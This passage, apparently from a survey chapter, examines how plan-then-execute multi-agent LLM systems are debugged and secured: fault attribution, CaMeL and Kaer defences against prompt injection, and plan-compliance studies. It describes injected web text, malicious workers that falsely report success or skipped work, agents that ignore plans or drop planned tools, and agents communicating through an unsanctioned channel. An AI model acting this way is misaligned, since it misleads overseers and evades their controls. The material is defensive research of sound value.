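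Approving one plan instead of every action reduces the number of prompts, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists it among the main remedies for approval fatigue. A plan also shows the user the overall purpose better than a series of isolated commands does. But a single approval covers many actions the user hasn't seen, and the agent may not keep to the plan. A system can limit this risk by asking again only when an action is hard to undo or falls outside the approved task.

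Refusing an action can be just as ambiguous as approving a plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent refused permission to run a command can often reach the same goal another way. This helps if the user objected only to the command, but not if they objected to the goal.

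## How does recorded data flow help to trace faults and limit harm?

If the recommendation in the supplier example turns out to be wrong, someone has to find out which subtask caused the mistake and which other results it affected. They can follow the arrows backwards from a bad result to find the subtasks that could have caused it, and forwards to find everything it may have affected. Software can also use this record during a run to check where a piece of data came from before a worker acts on it.

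### Tracing backwards and forwards

A node could have caused a bad result if it produced that result or if a path of arrows leads from it to the node that did. The bad result may have affected any node that a path leads to. For the supplier plan, this gives:

| Bad result | Possible causes | Possibly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements (1) | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Report on Y (3) | 1, 3 | 6, 7 |
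| Exchange rates (5) | 5 | 6, 7 |
| Comparison (6) | 1 to 6 | 7 |
| Recommendation (7) | 1 to 7 | nothing further |

If the report on Y is bad, an investigator can rule out the other two checks (nodes 2 and 4) and the exchange rates (node 5) without opening their logs. If only the final recommendation is known to be bad, the investigator can't rule out any node from the graph alone, because every node leads to the recommendation, and has to work backwards one node at a time. If all of node 6's inputs are correct and its output is wrong, the fault arose at node 6. If the report on Y was already wrong, the investigator checks node 3 and its input in the same way.

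A second bad result can shorten the list of possible causes. If the reports on X and Y are both wrong and have a single cause, it must be node 1. But a correct report on Z doesn't rule out an error at node 1, because the worker may have misread a delivery deadline that Z meets either way.

The forward list shows what to check or rerun, but it may be longer than necessary, since a worker can receive a bad input and ignore it. Recording individual values instead of whole reports would shorten the list only for steps run by ordinary code, because when a language model writes a report, any part of its input may influence any part of its output.

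The list of nodes traced backward from a failure can also omit the cause. The planner writes every node's instructions but isn't a node itself, and it was the root cause of 30% of the failures in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*. Information can also travel by routes that the graph doesn't record, such as a shared file.

### How often do models find the fault?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed Atomic Task Graph, were the first to measure how well language models locate faults in multi-agent systems, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. For each failure, experts identified the responsible agent and the "decisive" step, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

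This was hard even for people. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own first judgements.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o in three ways: all at once, one step at a time, and by repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5% accuracy. It was best at finding the exact step when it read one step at a time, but with only 14.2% accuracy. On the shorter logs, with at most 10 steps, random guessing would have found the step 19% of the time. On the longest, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

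The models were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the logs from one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were often wrong about individual failures. That may be enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first.

Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether information about dependencies helps to trace failures. They gave Anthropic's Opus 5 the same failures in increasingly structured forms. The first was the raw log, and the second grouped consecutive steps by the same agent. The third, an "influence graph", added a summary of what each group received and produced, and arrows showing where a later group reused earlier work in a way connected to the failure.

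In the full method, one agent builds a graph suited to the particular log, and another investigates it. The investigating agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the raw log confirms that the error came from there. On the 125 shorter logs that the model could process, the results were:

| What the model received | Correct step | Accuracy |
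|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 58 of 125 | 46.4% |
| Steps grouped by agent | 61 | 48.8% |
| Influence graph | 65 | 52.0% |
| Custom graph, read in one go | 63 | 50.4% |
| Custom graph, explored step by step | 69 | 55.2% |

The influence graph led to only four more correct answers than grouping alone, which could easily be chance. The graph added both summaries and arrows, so the test cannot separate their effects. Better models made a much larger difference. GPT-4o had found the right step 13.5% of the time when it read the same kind of log all at once and without the correct answer to the task.

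Simple grouping helped weaker models far more, raising Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 19.8% to 45.2%. The full method also raised Sonnet 4's accuracy in locating mistakes at step 5 or later from 10.8% to 40.5%.

Bakish and colleagues report that the full method came within three steps of the right answer 84% of the time, but three steps on either side can cover most of a log of at most 10 steps. On the longer logs, which came from a carefully built system, the method found the exact step in only 29.3% of cases, compared with 22.4% for reading the raw log.

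These results probably understate how much a recorded plan could help, because none of the tests used an exact record of data flow. Who&When contains what each agent produced but not what it received, so the model had to guess from the log how data passed between agents. An executor that passes data along a dependency graph can record this exactly, with almost no extra work.

Dependencies between types of error can also help. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) built graphs whose nodes are types of error instead of subtasks. An arrow from A to B means that A usually comes first and that B is more common in runs with A than in runs without it. To test some of the arrows, they had a model correct error A in an old run and replay the later reasoning with the original tool results, then checked whether B disappeared.

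A model that has found one error can use this graph to look for others that often follow. With the graph, GPT-oss-120B's score for identifying error types on one set of research tasks rose from 25.8 to 37.2, and its score for locating errors rose from 16.9 to 28.0. On software tasks, its score for identifying error types also rose, but its score for locating errors fell slightly, from 2.6 to 1.6. Hou and colleagues built each graph from all the annotated runs in a benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from patterns in the test cases themselves.

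### Tools that help people investigate

Models still miss about half of the faults even in short logs, so developers must do much of the investigation themselves. *DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a run into three layers. The top layer shows each plan, the status of its steps and the reason for any change of plan. The middle layer lists what the agents did for a particular step, and the bottom layer contains the original logs. A developer can see that a step failed, open it and go straight to the relevant part of the log.

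Twelve developers each investigated two failed runs of Magentic-One, Microsoft's centrally controlled system. They had 20 minutes per run and used DiLLS for one and a plain chronological log for the other. They reported an average of 3.67 faults with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and their confidence was also higher with DiLLS, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.42. The extra faults were mainly poor plans and skipped steps, which are hard to notice when reading messages one by one.

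There was no verified list of faults to check against, so some of the extra faults may have been false alarms. People using DiLLS agreed more, with 58% of the reported faults found by all three people who examined the run, compared with 20% with the plain log. But the people using DiLLS had read the same summaries, which could have led them to the same mistakes.

The summaries are based partly on the system's own reports of its progress, which can be wrong. In one run, the agents followed a new plan, returned to an article they had already found, and again failed to extract the required information. The system recorded this as progress, and the participant noticed the problem only after checking the details.

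*InconLens* presents a tool for a different problem, in which the same request succeeds on one run and fails on the next. The runs may use different agents and tools, which makes them difficult to compare line by line, so the tool looks for shared milestones, such as "found the exchange rate". It splits the orchestrator's messages wherever the subject changes sharply, and a language model describes each part. A model also suggests which milestones depend on which others. Developers can correct both the milestones and the dependencies.

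The tool then draws all the runs as bands flowing from one milestone to the next. Green means success, red means failure and orange means recovery after an initial failure. In a case study, a developer examined five failed attempts to rebalance an investment portfolio. Some runs had become stuck searching websites for prices, and the logs showed that a test to keep out bots had blocked them. Runs that switched to fetching prices with a script got further. The developer concluded that the orchestrator should change its approach sooner when an agent is stuck.

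The evidence for this tool is weaker than the evidence for DiLLS. The developer in the case study had helped design the tool, and the only other evaluation was interviews with five experts who used it on the same portfolio task. The experts liked the tool and found it easy to use, but nobody compared their findings with those of people using ordinary logs.

### What does a fixed plan protect against?

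A web page may contain text that someone wrote to influence an agent. If the agent treats that text as an instruction, the result is an indirect prompt injection. A step-by-step agent is exposed to this because it chooses each action from everything in its context, including the pages it has read. If a planner finishes the plan before any worker opens a page, text on the page cannot add a step. ReWOO has this protection because it cannot replan, although the same limitation was a weakness when its tools failed.

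Suppose supplier Y's page lists a false price, far below the real one. The worker at node 3 copies the false price into its report, so node 6 ranks Y first and node 7 recommends Y. Every subtask runs in the right order and the plan never changes, but the recommendation is wrong. If someone later discovers the real price, forward tracing shows that the comparison and the recommendation need to be redone.

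A fixed graph also specifies little of what happens inside a node. The worker checking Y may run its own loop and decide what to do after reading the page. Although it cannot add an eighth subtask, it can misuse any tool it has. The executor therefore needs to limit each worker's tools. The worker checking Y, for example, needs to read web pages but not to send emails or make payments.

### Labels that follow the data

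CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a fixed plan more strictly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One language model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never what the tools return, and writes the plan as a Python program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from.

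Untrusted data can still influence which part of the program runs. If the program says to order a credit report on the cheapest supplier, a false quote can make it order one on Y. The false quote cannot cause a payment to Y unless the program already contains that step.

The interpreter also attaches labels to values and checks them against rules before each tool call. A value computed from several others depends on all of them, so it has to keep their restrictions. In the supplier example, the labels might look like this:

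| Value | Source | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | Company file | Staff |
| Y's price | Y's website | Anyone |
| Comparison with the budget | Both | Staff |

If the program put the comparison in an email to Y, the interpreter would block the call, even if the message never mentioned the budget directly. Another rule could require bank details to come from the company's own records, which would stop a payment to an account number taken from a web page. Neither rule would catch the false quote, because a label records where a price came from, not whether it is true.

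The rules also have to be fairly specific. A ban on emailing anything derived from a website would stop the system from sending the final recommendation to the person who asked for it.

### What does this protection cost?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections in AgentDojo, a standard test, while completing a comparable number of tasks. In newer tests with several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues found a much larger drop in completed tasks. They ran five models on 112 professional tasks in which an orchestrator directed four specialised agents. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points.

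The researchers had enabled no rules about where data could go, so the whole loss came from fixing the program in advance and keeping the two models apart. Rules that block legitimate actions would presumably increase the loss. The planning model also has the difficult task of writing code to handle a tool's output without seeing it. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before the system worked reasonably well.

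They also found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. If the orchestrator's program pastes one worker's report into another's instructions, the second worker treats those instructions as coming from a trusted user, so its planning model directly reads any untrusted text in the report. In one experiment, text planted in a database had no effect on the plans of the first two agents but added an action to the plan of the third.

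Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this weakness exists in any system where agents call one another as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and users can request any combination of tool calls. In such a system, some request will make one agent put an untrusted result into another agent's instructions, so the second agent's plan will depend on that result.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and values keep their labels when they move between agents. The plan format from He and colleagues also separates a node's instruction from its inputs, but their workers read both, so the separation alone does not provide this protection.

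In a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, multi-CaMeL completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL. The gap was 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

The benefit depended heavily on the model. Without any protection, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1% of cases, against Fable 5 in 1.5% and against GPT-5.5 in none of 949. A developer using GPT-5.5 would therefore have given up completed tasks for no measurable gain in this test. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to their target have had some success against every leading model tested. The loss of completed tasks is easier to justify for an agent that can make payments than for one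 that only summarises web pages.

### Can a system replan safely?

A fixed plan fails when a website is down or a file is missing. To repair it, the planner needs information about what went wrong, which it usually gets from the worker's reply. If that reply contains text from an untrusted page, or if the worker is malicious, the reply can influence the new plan. Replanning this way removes the protection that came from writing the plan first.

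*Kaer* addresses this by limiting what a worker can send to the planner. A worker that fails must choose one or more reasons from a fixed list, such as "information not found" or "capability not granted". The planner receives these reasons and suggested repairs, but none of the worker's own text. A worker can report 12 of the 13 reasons, alone or in combination, which allows at most 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different messages.

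If the worker checking supplier Y cannot find a price, the planner might name another source, give the job to a different worker or add a step to look for the price list. The planner can make repairs using only seven operations, including repeating, adding, removing and reassigning subtasks, and it cannot change completed work.

The orchestrator then checks that the new plan gives each worker only the tools and models its subtask permits, and that each result goes only to agents on an approved list. It can check where results go because the plan records the dependencies between subtasks. If a repair needs an ability that the user hasn't authorised, the orchestrator must ask the user. During the run, a separate gateway blocks any tool call outside the worker's permissions.

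The researchers tested the system on 14 tasks with hidden obstacles, such as a broken document reader. They ran each task five times normally and carried out 820 attacks in which one worker was malicious. They compared the system with a version that let workers explain failures in free text, with Magentic-One, which has no special protection, and with ControlValve, which decides before the run which agents may act and in what order.

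| System | GPT-5.6 Sol: tasks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol: attacks blocked | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: tasks completed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kaer* | 64.3% | 92.3% | 41.4% | 79.9% |
| Same system, free-text reasons | 74.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| ControlValve | 54.3% | 69.8% | 54.3% | 78.7% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4% | 35.0% | 84.3% | 50.1% |

Comparing the fixed list with free-text reasons isolates the list's effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the list cut successful attacks from 199 to 63, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 10 percentage points. With a third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the system with the list blocked more attacks and completed slightly more tasks. Safe replanning still greatly reduces task completion, since Magentic-One completed far more tasks than either version with all three models.

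Much of the loss came from information that the list cannot express. If Y's website gives a new address for the price list, the worker can report that it didn't find the price, but it cannot pass the address to the planner. The planner may then try one repair after another until it reaches its limit.

The fixed list also offers no protection when a worker reports success. In most of the remaining attacks, the malicious worker did this and either passed harmful text to the next worker as an ordinary result or claimed to have finished work it had skipped. An added language model therefore checks each result reported as successful. This model reads the untrusted text, but if it rejects a result, it can send the planner only reasons from the same list. When the malicious worker always reported success, the check raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% with both GPT-5.6 models.

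A dishonest worker can still choose a false reason. It might claim that an input is missing, and the planner might then send it another subtask's result. The approved list limits which results it can receive, and a cap on repairs limits how often it can try.

*Kaer* doesn't try to guarantee correct results. The added check can test whether a report on supplier Y follows the instructions, but a false price in the right format would probably pass. A planner can reduce this risk by adding a subtask that confirms the price with a second source before the comparison begins.

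## When does the plan give its overseers a false picture?

Someone who oversees a system by watching its plan assumes that the agents do what the plan lists and that the plan lists everything that matters. Experiments show that agents often don't follow the plan when nothing enforces it. Even when a run follows the plan exactly, the plan can leave out something that matters.

### Do agents follow the plans they write?

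Oota and colleagues had each of three models write a plan for every task, then put the plan in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent running on the same model. The software did not force the agent to follow the plan.

A program then compared the plan with the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan if every step the program could score appeared among the actions in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. For example, if the plan is to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine, an agent that searches two countertops before finding the mug still follows the plan, but one that never cleans the mug doesn't.

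The share of runs that kept the plan was:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Most runs broke the plan on the first three benchmarks, and so did most of Qwen's runs on WebArena.

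Agents kept to longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 kept 39.2% of its plans with 4 or 5 steps and 10.0% of those with 8 to 10. Much of this drop is expected, because a single missing step means the run didn't keep the plan. If an agent departed from every step at the same rate, doubling a plan's length would square the share of runs that kept it, so 39.2% would fall to about 15%. On the household tasks, Qwen kept 36.5% of the shorter plans but only 1.2% of the longer ones, below the roughly 13% that the same calculation predicts.

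These percentages are approximate, because it is often unclear whether a run followed its plan. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed on only 71. Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the program and each person. An overseer comparing a log with a plan by eye would face the same difficulty.

### What does enforcement add?

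The obvious reply is to let code control the order of the steps. Oota and colleagues tested this too, with a separate executor for each kind of planning. DeepSeek-V4's success rates were:

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | One fixed plan, enforced | Best enforced method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 91.8% (search) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 44.2% (orchestrator with workers) |
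| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 58.0% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% (search) |

The rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld comes from the search method, which makes about three attempts per task, resets the environment before each one and has a judge pick the best. Extra attempts don't explain all of the gain, since three ordinary ReAct runs with the same judge reached only 52.6%. But a system that has already paid a supplier can't reset its environment and try another plan. Enforcing one fixed plan raised the score by 7.6 percentage points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on software repairs, but lowered it by 10 on WebArena.

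Even when the plan is enforced, some of its steps may never finish. The researchers treated the enforced runs as faithful by construction because the executor's records show that it started the steps in order. In one set of software repairs, DeepSeek-V4's orchestrator planned an average of 13.7 steps per task but completed only 2.0 of them, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. Yet this was the most successful method on that benchmark.

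A screen that ticks off each step when it starts would mislead its users. It needs separate marks for started, finished and skipped steps. Even a "finished" mark may be based only on the worker's own report.

### Can an agent follow a plan by habit?

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind *Select-Then-Decompose*, analysed 21,120 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent with four models. SWE-agent's standard plan for repairing software has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They compared this plan with having no plan and with six variations that removed a phase, added one, changed the order or repeated the plan during the run.

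They scored each run by combining three fractions:

- coverage: the share of planned phases that appeared
- order: the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances were in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases
- fidelity: the number of planned phases divided by the number of phases that were in the plan, the run or both

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

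Suppose an agent finds the code, patches it and submits it without testing. Coverage and order are both 2/4 and fidelity is 1, so compliance is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. That score might look like moderately good compliance, even though the agent skipped every test. An overseer needs to see which phases are missing as well as the score.

High compliance can also mislead because an agent that appears to follow the standard plan may just be doing what it would have done anyway. When the researchers removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases. GPT-5 mini did much the same, but often didn't reproduce the bug. Both had presumably learned this routine in training.

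Changing the plan helps show whether an agent is following it or just doing what it usually does. When Devstral-small was told to patch the code before writing the reproduction test, it often wrote the test first. A developer could run a similar trial by making a harmless change to a familiar plan and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes too. This matters most for unusual steps, because an agent that has followed a hundred ordinary plans may still skip an instruction to consult the legal department before replying to a customer.

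Removing the plan did lower the success rate of all four models, and Liu and colleagues conclude that a plan with a missing phase hurts performance more than having no plan. GPT-5 mini, for example, did much worse when the plan left out validation, the phase in which it normally finds and corrects bad patches. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is less useful. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 tasks, so many of its runs failed because it couldn't use the tools at all.

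Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, so the reminders may have helped the others mainly by refocusing them on the task. Reminders are easy to add, but the agent can still ignore the plan.

Some departures from the plan are sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction phase for easy bugs, and its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though this difference could be chance. For Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. Liu and colleagues recommend using compliance as a signal rather than maximising it. That is good advice for steps that serve only to complete the task, but an approval step exists for the overseer's benefit, so code should enforce it even when skipping it would be faster.

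### Do workers follow an orchestrator's plan?

Both studies mainly test single agents. One method in the first study uses an orchestrator with workers, and on household tasks the workers completed 79% to 85% of the planned steps on average. Each run had a limited number of actions, so some of the remaining steps may have been missed because the run ended, and these figures don't show how often workers ignored their instructions. In plan-then-execute orchestration, the executor decides when each subtask starts, so a worker can't put the draft recommendation before the comparison. But within a subtask, a worker may still receive several steps as text and carry out only some of them.

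*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) measured how often specialist agents followed an orchestrator's plan when analysing energy use in buildings. The orchestrator divides each request among 11 specialists and specifies which tools they should use. In 2,650 test runs, the specialists followed the plan 82.7% of the time. When they departed from it, they dropped a planned tool in 59.0% of cases and added one in 3.5%. In the rest, they changed the inputs or made a mixture of changes. A dropped tool can mislead an overseer because the plan still lists a simulation or comparison that never ran.

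Specialists departed from the plan more often when they ran on larger models than the orchestrator's. Giving specialists larger models may therefore make the plan a less reliable guide to what they do.

Accuracy was 26.2% lower in runs with departures from the plan. The accuracy score compares the agents, tools and inputs with an expected answer, so dropping a correctly planned tool lowers it automatically. The lower score therefore doesn't show that every departure was a mistake. When specialists changed only a tool's inputs, accuracy was 9.9% higher, so forbidding all departures would also prevent some that help.

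An executor can catch skipped tool calls by comparing each worker's calls with the plan and not marking a node as done if a planned call is missing. This check would still accept a call with meaningless inputs, or one whose result the worker ignored.

### What can a completed node hide?

Now suppose every worker in the supplier plan makes every planned call. The requirements ask for delivery within five weeks, and supplier Y offers "four to six weeks". The worker at node 3 decides this is close enough and reports that Y meets every requirement. The graph correctly shows the node as complete, but the worker has made a decision the buyer might have wanted to make.

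A planner could expose this decision by giving delivery terms their own node. It can't do that for every judgement without making the graph unreadable and adding many handoffs. A simpler option is to require each report to include a list of doubtful points, and have code reject any report without one. The buyer would then see the delivery terms before the comparison starts. This works only if the worker recognises that it has made a judgement, because an empty list would also pass the check.

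A log of the worker's tool calls would show that it opened Y's delivery terms, but not how it weighed them against the requirement.

### Which information travels without an arrow?

Workers can also influence one another by routes that the plan doesn't contain. Suppose the worker checking supplier X (node 2) finds a year-old exchange rate and saves it in a shared folder, and the worker checking Z (node 4) uses it to convert Z's price. The plan has no path from node 2 to node 4, so an investigator who traces Z's wrong price backwards will examine nodes 4 and 1 and have no reason to open node 2's log.

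Such an error can also appear on one day and not the next, even though the plan is the same. Both checks start at minute 2, so if Z's worker looks in the folder first, it will find nothing and may fetch the current rate.

Software can detect this if it records what each worker actually reads and writes. Let W(u) be the set of items that node u wrote and R(v) the set that node v read. There is an unrecorded flow from u to v if some item x meets these conditions:

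- x is in both W(u) and R(v)
- u wrote x before v read it
- no arrow from u to v carries x

The executor could run this test after every node and draw any flow it finds as a dotted arrow. An investigator would then see the link between nodes 2 and 4. The file system or the tools should record each worker's reads and writes, because a worker that lists its own may leave some out.

A complete record shows that Z's worker opened the file, but not whether the number in it affected the report. It also leaves out influences that don't involve shared data. If a credit-reference service allows ten searches a day and X's worker uses all ten, the search for Y will fail, even though neither worker has read anything the other wrote.

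Another approach is to close the routes in advance. *Kaer* prohibits direct messages between agents, and its workers can't create new agents. The orchestrator carries all data from one subtask to the next. These rules are stronger than a request in a prompt because software enforces them, whatever the workers write.

Controls on communication between workers cover only the routes that the designers have thought of. For example, two workers that can edit the same database could leave information there for each other without sending a message. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned channel. Giving each worker separate storage and accounts would remove more of these routes, but would make it harder for workers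 to edit a shared document or use one another's findings.

### What do summaries leave out?

Information can also be lost along a recorded arrow. Suppose the company's requirements run to twelve pages, and node 1 reduces them to a ten-item list that omits a safety certificate. The three workers check the ten items carefully. Supplier Y meets them all, so the final recommendation states that Y meets every requirement. Each node did its job with the information it received, and the list passed along every arrow as planned.

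Some orchestrators discourage the extra check that might catch this. The planning prompt that Zhu and colleagues published in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* tells the model to treat intermediate files as "Ground Truth" and adds, "Do not create verification tasks unless a clear error signal exists". The rule is useful because a planner could otherwise keep adding checks, and a separate evaluator reviews the results in this system. But a missing requirement produces no error signal, and the list looks just as tidy without it.

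One remedy is to keep the original document and have the worker cite the relevant page for each item, so that a reader can check the ten items quickly. Somebody also has to read the document for omissions, because the citations won't show that the eleventh item is missing. The best time to do this is before the supplier checks begin, when an omission is easiest to fix.

The checker may be another language model, which could overlook the same clause. It must also read the full document, so the check takes the most compute when documents are long, which is when summaries are most useful. A developer might reserve the check for nodes like node 1, whose output reaches almost everything else in the plan.

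### Which changes need fresh approval?

A user may have approved a plan that the system has since revised. A simple remedy is to ask for approval again whenever the planner adds or removes a node or an arrow. If supplier Z's website is down and the planner deletes the check on Z, the user would find out that the comparison now covers only two companies.

This rule misses changes that don't alter the structure. For example, the planner could tell the worker at node 3 to check only the "main items", allow that worker to send emails, or give node 3 to a different worker.

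A stricter executor could store everything the user approved, including each node's instructions, worker, tools and recipients, and pause if any of these changed. The user would then see every revision to the plan, but the executor would pause for a corrected spelling mistake as well as for a new payment, and people who receive too many approval requests tend to stop reading them.

A workable compromise is for code to allow retries and replacement workers with the same permissions, but ask the user before a revision does any of the following:

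- removes or rewords a check
- gives a worker a new tool
- sends data to a new recipient
- adds an action that the user can't undo

The executor can log other changes for later review. Someone still has to label which nodes are checks, and a change to an unlabelled node could matter just as much. If node 1 isn't labelled, for example, the planner can rewrite its instructions so that the worker extracts only the "key" requirements. This weakens all three checks without changing their wording.

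Renewed approval is also required only when the written plan changes, so a worker that changes its approach while keeping the same instructions won't trigger a request.

### What if the planner misunderstands the request?

The hardest errors to notice are those the planner makes before the other agents start work. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, that an orchestrator's weaknesses can become bottlenecks for the whole system. If the orchestrator divides the task badly or chooses the wrong specialist, the mistake affects every agent that depends on that decision. The workers generally can't see the full task, so they are poorly placed to object.

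They also tend to accept flawed input without questioning it. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing agent calculates the materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. A person might have wondered why demand had risen tenfold. The report is a risk analysis, so it explains how such failures can happen but doesn't estimate how often they do.

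In the building-energy tests, a strong orchestrator kept accuracy high even with small specialist models, while stronger specialists did little to help a weak orchestrator. Half of the runs scored above 70%, 46.1% scored below 30%, and only 3.8% fell in between. Jiang and colleagues attribute this split to early planning errors that spread through the later steps.

Their accuracy score probably exaggerates the orchestrator's importance, because it mostly measures the orchestrator's own decisions, such as which agents and tools to use. Kim and colleagues found the opposite in their web-browsing tests, where strong workers made up for a weak orchestrator. The planner's effect on the quality of the result therefore seems to vary with the task.

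When the planner misunderstands a request, the plan and the workers' results can still look consistent to an overseer. Suppose the company wants a supplier for a three-year contract, but the planner treats the request as a single purchase. All three workers then check prices for one order. None of them receives the original request, so none can detect that its subtask doesn't fit it. Rules that keep each instruction self-contained, like the one in He and colleagues' planner, have this drawback.

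A simple calculation shows what the overseer loses. Assume that anyone who reads the request has a 10% chance of misunderstanding it in this way. When one planner reads it for everybody, all three reports are wrong together 10% of the time, and they never disagree about the type of contract. If three workers each read the request independently, the chance that they all get it wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The chance that some do and others don't is

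1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%

Those disagreements would take time to resolve, but they would alert the overseer that the request was ambiguous. When three workers take their instructions from one planner, their matching reports are no evidence that the planner understood the request. The calculation probably overstates the advantage of independent workers, since agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Reid and colleagues call this kind of shared weakness "monoculture collapse".

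The orchestrator may also write the account that the overseer reads. In the building-energy system, it combines the specialists' results into an executive summary with the main figures. If it has misinterpreted the request, the plan, the workers' instructions and the summary will still be consistent with one another, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The overseer has to compare them with the original request.

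A second model could do this before the run starts, but results from Oota and colleagues suggest that a general rating of the plan would help little. They had a different model from the one that wrote the plans rate plans for household tasks from 0 to 3. This judge saw the goal and the plan but not the run that followed. The correlation between its ratings and success was never above 0.18, so the ratings explained at most about 3% of the variation in success. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote for the ReAct agent averaged 2.84, and 48% of those runs succeeded. Its plans for the search method averaged only 2.53, but 91% of those runs succeeded.

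Most of the plans scored well, which left little variation to explain, and many runs may have failed because of poor execution. The test also didn't measure whether a judge can spot a misunderstood request. Still, a high rating should give an overseer little reassurance.

A narrower check might work better. Before it sees the plan, the second model could list what the result must achieve, using only the original request. For the supplier task, the list might include "prices for all three years". A person or another program could then check the plan for each item. Using a model from a different developer would reduce the risk of shared mistakes, but both models could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the second model's approval would then make the error look more credible. Asking the user whether the company wants a single order or a three-year contract would be more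 reliable, if one of the models detects the ambiguity.

The executor could also give the worker at node 7 the original request, to test the recommendation against what the user asked for. This catches some errors in the plan and some that arise after planning. But the check happens only after the system has done all the other work, including sending any emails and making any purchases. It also gives one more worker access to the whole request, which may include confidential details such as the company's maximum budget. If that worker also reads suppliers' websites or can send messages, the check creates a new way for those details to leak.
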